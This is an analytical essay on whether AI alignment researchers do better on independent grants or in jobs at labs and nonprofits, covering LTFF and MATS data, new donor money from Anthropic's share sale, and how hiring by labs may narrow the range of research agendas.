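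Visa rules can make it hard for some immigrants to live on grants. Many foreign researchers and engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which require a sponsoring employer, and a personal grant from a charity doesn't normally count as a job. To work independently, they may have to leave the country or find an organization willing to employ them.

People can avoid some of the risk by starting in their spare time, as Byrnes did, but not everyone has the energy. In 2023 a programmer who hoped to do alignment research full-time said they were too tired after work to write the posts that might impress a funder, and worried that publishing good ideas could help people build more powerful AI. The LTFF sometimes funded research alongside a job. One borderline application, whose details the fund disguised, was for $6,000 to pay someone in industry to work on interpretability at weekends.

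The people who can last longest on grants therefore tend to have savings, a partner with a salary or few people to support. None of this makes someone a better researcher. If funders want the best independent researchers, they may have to pay more to those with higher costs or guarantee funding for longer.

### Stipends and salaries

In the discussion below *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager put most of the LTFF's grantees between graduate students and early-career professors, and so thought famous professors were a poor comparison. The manager thought the same of salaries across the University of California, because most of its campuses are in cheaper places than the San Francisco Bay Area. For a recent graduate, $100,000 a year may be more than a university would pay, but it has to cover insurance and gaps between grants as well as living costs.

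Nonprofit employers often spend more. Apollo's $150,000 to $250,000 per technical employee covered computing and overheads as well as salary. An independent researcher has to fund these extras separately or do without them.

The pay gap between grants and jobs is widest at the frontier labs, where employees may also own shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell stock. At $100,000 a year, an independent researcher would take ten years to earn $1 million before tax. Anthropic's recent success makes this an extreme comparison, and a new employee can't expect to do as well as one who joined years ago. Still, someone who could get a job at such a company gives up a lot of money by living on grants.

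### Will money from AI pay for longer grants?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion on 23 November. An estimate four days earlier, when the share price was higher, was $156 billion. The company's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, but the pledges are not legally binding.

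One-thousandth of $144 billion would pay 288 people $100,000 a year for five years. But most of the money is not readily available to individual researchers. About half is in a fund that Anthropic owns, and the company has not said when the fund will start paying out. The examples in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

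Employees' donations look more promising. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organizations linked to effective altruism. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh says funders are very interested in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees.

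Money from Anthropic employees may be slow to arrive. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will probably put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charity later. These funds pay out only around a quarter of their money each year, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

The annual total may also be much smaller than the $37 billion or more in Ransohoff's estimate, which Lundin relied on. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that the estimate assumes donors will give about 10% a year, while rich Americans in earlier periods gave about 1% to 1.5%. At those rates, $37 billion would become $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion. The contributor also thinks the estimate could be far too low.

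Even 1% of the smallest of these figures, $3.7 billion, would support 370 independent alignment researchers at $100,000 a year. Giving this out in grants of $42,000 would take about 880 grants every year, more than the LTFF made in its whole existence, while five-year grants of $500,000 would take 74. Donors with a lot of money and few people to assess applications therefore have a practical reason to make longer grants, although they could save just as much time by funding organizations.

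The source of the money is another problem. Zhang was already worried in 2024 that most large funders had investments in AI companies or close ties to their leaders. A researcher whose next grant depends on Anthropic's share price may find it harder to criticize Anthropic. A five-year grant paid in advance would reduce that pressure, because the researcher wouldn't have to seek new funding every six months, as they would with six-month grants.

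Some researchers will probably get grants that support them for years, because a single donor who trusts them can decide to pay, as McCaleb did for Byrnes. Newcomers have no track record to justify a commitment of that size. The new money is more likely to improve their chances of a first short grant, or to create more jobs they can apply for when that grant ends.

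## Whether people do better research alone or inside an organization

Even a researcher with five years of secure funding might do better work in a job. Gleave thought most people would, because an organization can offer structure and mentorship. Wentworth thought the field needed people who were free of existing organizations' ways of framing the problem. Nobody seems to have compared similar people in the two settings, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from surveys of former MATS fellows and funders' comments on their own grantees.

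### Where MATS fellows went

The newest survey dates from the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the answers, covers 123 respondents and gives no response rate. MATS said around that time that it had trained more than 450 researchers, so at most about 27% of them replied. According to the analysis, the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

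The newest survey's employment figures are hard to believe. It breaks down 106 of the respondents by cohort, and adding the cohorts together puts about 95% of them at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier lab, so most people would have to be in both groups. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organizations, from 50% to somewhat over 80%. The survey also has no separate figure for independent researchers, so it can't show how they compare with employees.

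| | Early to mid 2024 | December 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom MATS asked | Alumni of the first four programmes | Fellows from the spring 2024 extension | Alumni of the first eight programmes |
| Replies | 72 (46%) | 18 (50%) | 123 (rate not given) |
| Employed in the field | 49%, including interns | 6% or about 17% at safety organizations | No reliable figure |
| Independent | 29% | 33% | No figure |
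| In a PhD | No separate figure | 22% | No separate figure |
| Elsewhere | 1.4% on making AI more capable; the rest unclear | 17% without work, 6% building skills in industry | No figure |

The December 2024 follow-up gives the most detail but covers very few people. Six were independent, four were doing PhDs, three had no work, one had co-founded an organization and one was building skills in industry. MATS gives the share at established organizations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another. The higher figure would mean three people worked at established organizations, bringing the total to 18.

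The larger survey from 2024 leaves a lot of room for error because only 72 of about 157 eligible alumni replied. Of those 72, 21 were independent. The true share among all eligible alumni would be 13% if none of the others were independent and 68% if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely.

MATS also says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, compared with one in thirty in Hobbhahn's cohort. Founding an organization may therefore be a more common way to leave independent research than his cohort suggests.

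### Who becomes independent

Many of the independents in these surveys may have wanted a job. Almost all the spring 2024 fellows who answered MATS's survey at the end of their extension hoped to join an existing safety organization. Some later did independent research while looking for a permanent position. Comparing independents with employees would therefore partly mean comparing people employers had turned down with people they had hired.

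Selection can produce a large gap between employed and independent researchers even if the setting makes no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all researchers are strong. Strong researchers do good work 60% of the time and the others 20% of the time, wherever they work. Employers hire 70% of the strong researchers and 30% of the others, and everyone else works alone. Employees then do good work 48% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%), and independents only 32% of the time (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%). Someone who saw only those two rates might conclude that jobs improve research. The bias could also run the other way, if the people with the best ideas turn down jobs to pursue them.

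*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts, suggests that comparing people whose applications looked equally good wouldn't be enough to solve this problem. In the three cohorts where it tested this, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but barely predicted how well they did. Employers who have worked with a candidate know much more than an application contains, and a researcher studying the applications can't adjust for what only the employer knows.

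Mentors' ratings have problems too. Mentors scored fellows on several qualities, but one overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the scores. Some of the variation that the applications failed to predict may have been noise in the ratings.

Differences in when people finished training also distort the comparison. In the 2025 survey, 17 of the 20 respondents whose last programme was in the fourth or fifth round had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of the 33 from the eighth. The earlier fellows had had longer to write. If the employees in a sample finished training earlier than the independents, that alone will give them more papers.

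### Who judges the work

The people who judge independent research have often funded it. To join the spring 2024 extension, a fellow needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. If a study counted a further grant from the same funders as a success, it would partly measure whether they still agreed with their earlier decision.

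In the LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe outcomes for some of the grants they found interesting. These accounts are useful, but the funder chose which grants to include. Another 13 grantees, who had received $529,819 in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. There is no reason to assume those grants failed, but an outsider can't include them in a success rate.

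A critic of the fund cited a small outside review in which independent researchers had done better than organizations among the fund's grantees, though the critic acknowledged that the sample was limited. The result is a reason to doubt that organizations always do better, but the independents might have been stronger because the fund was stricter with them than with organizations.

Even experienced people disagree about which researchers are good. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd discusses PIBBSS with Wentworth. PIBBSS is a smaller fellowship than MATS and supports more basic research. Wentworth thought its fellows seemed the most competent of any programme's, judging mainly by how smart they seemed in conversation or when presenting. Kidd replied that PIBBSS had only 12 fellows in its latest cohort, compared with 90 at MATS, and that several people had done both. Wentworth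 also believed that stronger researchers tended to choose harder, more theoretical problems. Someone who agrees with him will probably rate independent researchers more highly than someone who prefers experiments.

### What fellows say about working alone

Former fellows mostly say they prefer having other people around. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers accounted for a large part of what they gained from MATS, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One former fellow found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short grants too stressful after trying them. Kidd wrote that independent research was a worse option for many of the skilled people MATS rejected.

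These people had all chosen a programme with mentors, so someone like Wentworth, who wanted to direct his own work, might answer differently. The extension fellows had fewer events and saw their mentors less often than in the main programme, and all of them said this gave them more autonomy and time for their research. About three-quarters released results in some form. The fellows still had research managers, and many worked in a shared office, so their experience supports working in a loosely run organization as much as working independently.

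One MATS mentor complained that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with a clear result, even when the mentor would prefer them to spend the time thinking. That mentor had begun choosing people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Independents on six-month grants also need clear results, because they soon have to show a funder something. Kidd wanted some fellows to have one or two years of unconditional funding so that they could explore.

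### The sparse autoencoder case

The most direct comparison between independent researchers and a lab comes from research on how language models work internally. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe the model's internal activity using only a few features at a time from a long list, and people can tell what many of those features represent.

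The LTFF paid several independent researchers who worked on this method. One of them, Logan Smith, received $40,000 for six months. His grant was listed as funding for language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and writing, so he apparently changed direction after applying.

Zhang and colleagues describe LTFF grantees' interpretability work as quite similar to research that Anthropic published later. That research led to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had strengthened its internal feature for the bridge. Zhang, who wrote this part of the report, believed that Anthropic had since hired some of the grantees to continue their work. He is not an expert in the field, but his impression was that the independent work and Anthropic's included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

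A senior figure in technical AI safety read an earlier draft and strongly disagreed with Zhang's description. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because, although the two groups had published at around the same time, only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it.

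Supporters of long-term independence can point out that people with no employer reached a similar result at about the same time as one of the best-funded labs. Smith's grant would have paid for two or three months of one Apollo employee's work, by Apollo's own estimate of its costs. He also seems to have been free to drop one project for a better one.

Supporters of the bridge view can cite the same people's later jobs. If Zhang is right about the hiring, the grants let Anthropic see what these researchers could do, as Gleave hoped grants would. And if the senior figure is right, the independents had a good idea but needed an organization's resources to make a convincing case for it.

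Without the grants, Anthropic would probably still have published, so the field might have lost only some weeks and a second source of evidence. That second source is still useful, because when two groups reach similar results, it is less likely that either is mistaken. It is harder to know how often a grant like Smith's produces anything comparable, since the fund highlighted this one after the method had become famous.

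The LTFF later raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants. It thought other funders and employers had become more interested in the field, partly because of advances its grantees had helped make, and it wanted to encourage work on other agendas. On this view, independent researchers are most useful before a subject becomes popular, whether or not they stay independent afterwards.

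### Independence or a PhD

For many newcomers, the realistic alternative to a grant is a university place. In an online discussion of the LTFF, one of its managers called independent research "a pretty big trap" for certain people. The manager expected many great things to come from independent researchers but thought some would waste their abilities and have a bad time. A critic replied that graduate school can go wrong in the same ways and lasts 5 to 10 times as long, so the fund should be 5 to 10 times as hesitant to pay for it.

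The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, and believed the fund supported fewer people to attend it than to work independently. But the manager did not think the risk of a PhD rises in proportion to its length, because many people leave one that doesn't suit them. The critic accepted this and suggested telling independent grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money.

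How much longer a bad PhD lasts than a bad six-month grant depends on how readily people quit. If someone in an unsuitable five-year PhD has a 50% chance of quitting at the end of each year, they will lose an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 years, or about 1.9. That is roughly four times the length of the grant, though the full PhD is ten times as long. If their chance of quitting is only 10% a year, they will lose about 4.1 years on average, which is closer to the critic's estimate.

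Independent researchers can stay too long as well. Someone on six-month grants with a 50% chance of continuing after each one will spend an average of one year working independently. A PhD should be compared with that total time, and on these numbers it takes only about twice as long if people leave it readily.

A year at university may also do less harm when things go badly. When the LTFF paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, Zhang and colleagues judged that the degree carried less personal strain and risk than independent research. Universities provide more social support and mental health safeguards, which they thought was especially true of master's degrees compared with PhDs. A degree also helps with later applications. Mukobi produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early enough to save the fund some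 money.

Before the grant, he had a perfect grade average and had started a student alignment group, so he might have done well anywhere. The managers also expected him to get less mentorship on alignment than someone extending a MATS fellowship. That disadvantage would largely disappear for someone who already has a good mentor outside the university.

People also leave PhDs for good reasons. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Being able to leave was valuable to that person, whether or not the PhD was going well.

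### What a grant can buy

Some experiments cost very little. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical AI safety project, a study of whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He and his co-authors found that the models often didn't, even when they could probably have answered correctly. They published a paper and a set of tests.

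Fellows at an organization can now spend far more on computing. In autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow $8,000 a month for computing on top of a $5,000 monthly stipend. Clymer's whole grant would cover less than six days of that computing budget. An independent researcher who wanted the same budget for a year would need $96,000, which would almost double the cost of funding a researcher who lives on $100,000.

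Independent researchers are at the greatest disadvantage in very large experiments and in work on unreleased models. A funder could pay for the experiments, but a researcher still needs a lab's permission to test a safety method on its unreleased model or to change how the lab trains it. The disadvantage is smaller in studies of small models that anyone can download, and smallest in mathematics and conceptual work.

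Money can replace some of what an organization provides. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already done most of their research on activation addition, a way to steer a model by changing its internal activity, and written it up on LessWrong. The Long-Term Future Fund gave them $40,000 to work with outside writers on a version for academic readers. Its managers hoped this would cost less than asking senior alignment researchers to learn academic habits.

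Theorists need less equipment, but they may depend more on other people to notice their mistakes because they run fewer experiments that could reveal them. Wentworth thought a single collaborator had tripled his productivity. A theorist and a collaborator can work together without sharing an employer, though both still need funding.

### How AI agents change this

By 2026 independent researchers could use AI agents to write code and run experiments, so having no engineering colleagues is less of a handicap. The time saved depends on how much of a project is engineering. For the paper described in *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, building the idea and collecting results took four of about eight and a half months, and writing took most of the rest. If agents had done the building and experiments four times as fast, the project would have taken about five and a half months, and any further saving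 would have had to come mostly from the writing.

Labs can use agents too, and they can afford many more of them and use their newest models before anyone else. Kidd has described how automated researchers might run many small experiments in parallel if AI progress depended on finding better model designs or training settings. The same approach should work for alignment problems where a computer can score each attempt. A lab with 200 agents could then try 100 times as many ideas as an independent with two.

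The lab's advantage is smaller if a person has to check every result. If one researcher can properly assess five results a day, ten researchers at a lab can assess 50, however many agents they run, so the lab gets no more done per person than an independent researcher does. Independents should therefore compete better with labs on problems where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, provided that agents don't also learn to judge the answers.

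Some forecasts of much faster research don't distinguish between independent researchers and employees. In a rough calculation of how many people the field needs, Kidd assumed that AI systems could make every safety researcher 30 times as productive. Another researcher thought the calculation "a bit too wacky to be that informative". Even if the figure were right, an equal speed-up for everyone wouldn't change how productive independents are relative to employees.

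AI agents may also change which people are worth funding. Someone who helps run MATS has suggested that mentors will value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Independent researchers get practice at strategy because they choose their own problems. But agents make it easier for a weak researcher to produce an impressive-looking portfolio, so employers may rely even more on having worked with a candidate.

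### How to find out

The LTFF's old applications could be used for a better study than any of these surveys. Applicants who scored just above and just below its funding threshold should have been similar on average, so later differences between the two groups would mostly be due to the grant.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's threshold rose at the end of 2022 and several more times until about September 2023, but was back to roughly its early 2023 level when they wrote their report in 2024. An application that would have succeeded in early 2023 might have failed that September and succeeded again in 2024. A researcher could compare applicants with the same score across these three periods. The job market also changed over that time, but a steady trend in hiring would not rise and fall with the threshold.

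Comparing funded grant applicants with rejected ones would measure the effect of getting a grant, not whether independents do better than employees. Some of the rejected applicants will have found jobs, while others got money elsewhere or gave up. A study of the two settings could instead follow people who reached the last round of hiring at a safety organization, and compare those who narrowly got the job with those who narrowly missed it and went on to work independently.

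MATS also has a cut-off, but it is less useful. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and roughly the top 600 reached the final stage. *MATS fellow selection* found that mentors almost never chose anyone near the bottom of that group, so reaching the final stage made little difference to the people closest to the cut-off. It would be better to compare the people who got the last of the 120 offers with the 63 or so applicants on the waiting list.

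Rejection can itself affect what people do. Yale EA, a student group that ran a selective fellowship, suspected that people it turned down became less interested in getting involved. If rejected applicants give up because they are discouraged, a study comparing them with grant recipients will make the grant look more useful than it is. The study would have to follow everyone, including those who left the field, and could use public records to track people who ignored a survey.

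Funders could get even clearer evidence from a lottery among people who qualify for both a grant and a place at an organization, would accept either, and have no strong reason to prefer one. The funders would randomly assign each person to one or the other, with the same pay and computing budget. People like Wentworth would probably refuse to take part, so the result would apply mainly to people who are open to both.

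Reviewers should read the work without knowing where its author was employed, and should include some people who favor theory and some who favor experiments. The lottery would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who do good work. The 2024 MATS survey had about 35 respondents employed in the field and 21 independents, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 35 percentage points.

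A lottery of that size would take years to set up and follow. The LTFF study could begin sooner, because people who applied in 2023 have already had three years to produce something. Kidd has said that an independent analysis of MATS by a capable team would be better than an internal one. An independent team would also be better for the LTFF study, since the fund's former managers would otherwise be judging their own decisions.

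## What happens to the range of research when independents join labs

A researcher who joins a frontier lab may do better work there and still leave the field worse off if nobody else takes up their earlier problem. Comparing how well people work independently and at labs would not measure this loss. Its size depends on whether new employees give up their research agendas and how valuable those agendas were.

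### How a lab can narrow the field

Employees usually need a manager's support to lead a project, and they can't easily take a rejected project to a different company. Independent researchers have to persuade a funder, but they can try another one if the first says no.

Managers can also end work that is already under way. Google DeepMind has said it is cutting back part of its mechanistic interpretability research, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online magazine about AI. The LTFF also raised its standard for interpretability grants, but its applicants could still look for money elsewhere.

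The computing power available to researchers can affect what they work on, even without instructions from a manager. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, discuss the "hardware lottery", in which an idea catches on partly because it suits the machines people happen to have. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, with the help of graphics processors developed for video games. A lab already owns processors for training large language models, so its staff can easily start experiments on those models, but the same processors would help much less with Wentworth's theorems.

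Labs also control what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. People who expected a refusal were less willing to start the project. This is one person's account of one company, given anonymously for fear of retaliation. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought it would probably be different now.

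Klinger and colleagues recount a dispute in which Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models and eventually dismissed two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

### Outsiders as critics

Linchuan Zhang argued in 2024 that labs also influence people who don't work for them. AI companies pay for a large part of technical safety research, so many people in the field hope to work for one. Someone who wants a job at a company has a reason not to criticize it. Zhang therefore wanted funders to support some technical researchers outside the labs, who might be more comfortable saying that a lab was acting irresponsibly.

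This argument favors long-term independence over a short period of independence before a job. A person on a one-year grant who plans to apply to Anthropic next spring has almost as much reason to be tactful about the company as an employee does. Someone who plans to stay independent has less to lose by criticizing it, unless their funder also has ties to the company.

Zhang gave no example of a researcher who had kept quiet for this reason, though such cases would be hard to find because they leave no record. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* offers some evidence against his claim, reporting that researchers in the industry are quick to criticize labs whose safeguards they consider weak. But they may mostly be criticizing competitors, which is easier than criticizing their own employer.

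Employees may also know things that outsiders don't. If a company releases a model despite a warning about it, only someone inside may be able to tell the public. One critic of lab jobs doubts that new employees will have this opportunity, because companies tend to share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. The critic also expects a company to move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so an employee may get only one chance to speak.

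A nonprofit can employ critics too, so Zhang's argument doesn't require anyone to work alone. But nonprofits may have closer ties to the labs than they appear to. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has a founder and several researchers who used to work at frontier labs.

### What the field gains

A researcher inside a lab can run larger experiments and has a better chance of changing how the company trains its next model. An independent with the same idea has to hope someone at the company reads about it and has time to try it. Transformer reports that safety researchers at frontier labs have also persuaded their employers to set aside significant computing power for alignment. Some people worry, though, that companies use such work to look responsible while building more powerful systems.

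Research from a lab also tends to reach more people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) counted citations of papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities. Some of the difference probably comes from the fame of the companies' products, so joining OpenAI wouldn't by itself bring an unknown researcher ten times as many citations. Still, after years of publishing his technical work, Wentworth thought almost nobody had usefully built on it. A few interested colleagues at a lab could help an agenda like that more than the freedom to continue alone.

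### Counting research agendas

The effective number of agendas is one way to measure how widely a field spreads its effort. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Here s₁ is the share of researchers who work on the first agenda, s₂ the share who work on the second, and so on. If researchers split evenly over five agendas, N is 5. If nearly all work on one, N is a little above 1. Klinger and colleagues use the same sum of squared shares as one of their measures of variety in AI research.

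Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers. Sixty work at labs and split evenly over three agendas, so each agenda has a 20% share. The other forty are independents who split evenly over twenty other agendas, each with a 2% share. The sum of the squared shares is 3 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.02² = 0.128, so the effective number of agendas is 1 / 0.128, or about 7.8.

Thirty of the independents now join the labs and take up the labs' three agendas. The ten who remain independent each work on a separate agenda. The sum of squared shares rises to 3 × 0.3² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.271, and the effective number of agendas falls to 3.7. If all thirty had kept their own agendas after moving, the number would still be 7.8.

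| What happens | People on each of the labs' original agendas | Agendas with at least one person | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 20 | 23 | 7.8 |
| Thirty independents move and adopt the labs' agendas | 30 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Thirty move, and half of them keep their own agendas | 25 | 23 | 5.2 |
| Thirty move, and all of them keep their own agendas | 20 | 23 | 7.8 |
| Two move with their shared agenda, and twelve lab colleagues join them | 16 | 23 | 9.6 |

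The last row shows the best case for joining a lab. The move increases the range of research because an agenda that had two people now has fourteen and the labs' original agendas are less dominant.

The fall to 3.7 also overstates the effect of joining labs if the independents would otherwise have left the field. If the same thirty independents ran out of money and quit, 70 researchers would remain and the effective number would be about 4.0. Nearly all the loss comes from people dropping their agendas, whether they take a job at Anthropic or at a bank. Few independents can count on years of funding, so many of these agendas might not have lasted anyway.

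Funders could also replace the people who leave. If forty independents were again spread over twenty agendas after the labs had grown to ninety people, the effective number would be 6.1. A steady supply of bridge grants might keep the field fairly varied even if each person stayed independent for only about a year. But a new agenda may need much longer than that. Wentworth was still working on natural abstraction six years after his first grant, and a series of newcomers might have started six agendas in that time without finishing any.

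### Whether agendas move with people

Chris Olah's work on interpretability is the best-documented case of a research agenda surviving a change of employer. A critic commenting on Transformer's article says that OpenAI promoted this work on its homepage and that Olah later continued it at Anthropic, which he co-founded. The critic also saw a surge of interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp in 2021. However, Olah moved from one lab to another, and a founder has far more say over the agenda than an independent researcher joining a lab on a first contract.

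The agenda's popularity may also have reduced variety elsewhere. Suppose one of the labs' agendas in the invented field attracts one independent from each of the twenty pairs. That agenda now has forty people, and the effective number falls from 7.8 to 4.1 without anyone changing employer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them.

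If Zhang was right that Anthropic hired some of the LTFF grantees who worked on sparse autoencoders to continue that work, they kept their agenda. But Anthropic was already working on the same method, so hiring them added people to an existing agenda. Labs may often hire people whose interests already match theirs. If so, these moves narrow the field very little, because the people with unusual agendas are still outside the labs.

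People also leave labs. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, which Hilton now runs and where METR began as a project. This shows that a lab job needn't end a person's independence, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had stopped Christiano or Hilton from doing the research they wanted. If a researcher can leave with better skills and start an organization around their own agenda, the loss of variety may last only a few years.

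A lot of evidence shows that people move from universities to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and another study that found a growing number of established academics switching. Neither finding shows how many of these researchers changed subject. Klinger and colleagues left the question of whether researchers who move into industry then study different or narrower topics for future research.

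Houssard has some indirect evidence. Teams with both academic and company authors seemed to choose research questions closer to industry's than purely academic teams did, and their papers and code were more successful. Working with a company may have changed what the academics studied, or companies may have chosen academics who already shared their interests, which would fit the sparse autoencoder hires.

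### Company research and university research

Because few studies follow individuals, the main evidence on whether labs narrow research comes from comparing companies with universities. The largest comparison is Klinger and colleagues' analysis of AI preprints published up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to sort papers into topics by which words appeared together, then drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers that involved companies and 1,000 that didn't. The company papers were less varied on every measure they used. Companies concentrated on deep learning and the hardware for it, and did less research on other AI methods, health and ethics.

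The difference is less clear for individual organizations. The researchers compared 188 companies, universities and other bodies, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Across 18 versions of the calculation, companies' research was usually less varied than that of other organizations, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. The organizations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Google and Microsoft. The researchers urged caution about this ranking, but it suggests that prestige and close ties with industry may matter as much as whether the employer is a company. They did not claim that companies had caused the narrowing.

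Other studies mostly support this. Houssard cites Frank, who found AI research concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies took part. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) measured the novelty of 17,783 papers on language processing and 25,305 American patents from 2000 to 2022, counting documents as more novel if they combined methods, tools, datasets and metrics that were further apart in meaning. Academic work was more novel on average, especially in patents, while companies had an advantage in datasets.

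*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) measured novelty differently, by how unusual a combination of journals and conferences each paper cited. Academic papers were again more novel, while industry papers were more likely to have a high impact. Other researchers disagree, and Zhao and colleagues mention one study that found collaborations between companies and universities more novel. In their own results, collaboration helped patents but had little benefit for papers.

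A whole field could adopt the same surprising combination in the same year, so novel research isn't necessarily varied. These studies also don't favor people who work entirely alone. Zhao and colleagues review research which found that teams were more likely than single authors to combine familiar ideas in new ways. It also found that small teams were more likely to disrupt a field, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. If this applies to alignment, two or three independents working together may be more likely to produce original work than either a solitary researcher or a large lab team.

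The study closest to alignment is by Strauss and colleagues, who examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability. Companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Universities did almost all the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, where AI systems already in use could do serious harm.

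Many alignment researchers would be glad that companies concentrate on alignment, but this study doesn't show how many approaches to it the companies are trying, and it leaves out nonprofits and independent researchers. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare alignment agendas across labs, universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. The claim that labs would narrow alignment research therefore rests on an analogy with the rest of AI, where the evidence that companies do narrower research is reasonably good but the cause is uncertain.

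### When more agendas help

Klinger and colleagues give two reasons to value variety in research, and both apply well to alignment. If the dominant approach turns out to have a serious flaw, the field needs something else to switch to. Researchers also make progress by combining ideas from different traditions. AlphaGo, for example, joined deep learning with older methods of searching through possible moves. But some variety may be "dysfunctional", as when people stick to an old method because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one. An independent who chooses theory only because experiments cost too much would add to the effective number of agendas without necessarily helping the field.

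The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied how a scientific community should divide its people between rival methods. An invented example, loosely based on his model, shows why researchers shouldn't all choose the most promising one. Suppose agenda A has a 60% chance of being the right approach to alignment, agenda B has a 20% chance, and at most one is right. If n people work on the right approach, their chance of finishing in time is n / (n + 10), so each extra person helps less than the one before.

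If all 100 researchers work on A, the chance of success is 0.6 × 100/110, or about 55%. If 66 work on A and 34 on B, it is 0.6 × 66/76 + 0.2 × 34/44, or about 68%. The field does better with about a third of its researchers on B, even if everyone agrees that A is more promising.

More surprisingly, Kitcher argued that ambition can help with this. Suppose researchers on the successful agenda share the credit equally, and each person goes where their expected share is largest. Some will choose B because fewer people there would share the credit. In this example, 80 end up on A and 20 on B, and the chance of success is about 67%, almost as high as with the best split.

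Employment doesn't have to narrow research, since a manager who knew all this could assign a third of the staff to B. But a company pays for its own unpopular projects, while the benefits of variety go to the whole field. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would be better off if some of them kept developing an alternative. Three labs that each put everyone on A would produce the 55% result, even if each had made a sensible decision for itself.

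In the same model, variety can waste effort. Starting from the 66–34 split, moving one person to a third agenda would be worthwhile only if that agenda had more than about a 1.2% chance of being right. Many new agendas may have a lower chance than that. Splitting the field can also fail when research needs large teams. If A and B each needed at least 70 people to succeed, a 66–34 split would make both fail. Mathematical and conceptual agendas probably need fewer people than this, so the case for spreading out is stronger for the work that independents find easiest to do.

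Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated communities of researchers who learn from one another's results. If everyone sees every result right away, a run of unlucky results can persuade the whole community to abandon a good method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it was good. Communities that shared less information settled on the better method more often, but took longer.

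In a simpler invented case, a new method works in 60% of experiments and the old one in 50%. Five groups each run three experiments with the new method and drop it if fewer than two succeed. Each group has about a 35% chance of dropping it, so if the groups don't share results, the chance that all five drop it is about 0.5%. If they pool their 15 experiments and drop the method unless at least eight succeed, the chance that all five drop it is about 21%.

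But suppose the new method is worse than the old one and works only 40% of the time. The chance that at least one group will keep using it is about 89% if the groups don't talk and 21% if they pool their results. Researchers therefore do best to work separately at first and compare results later.

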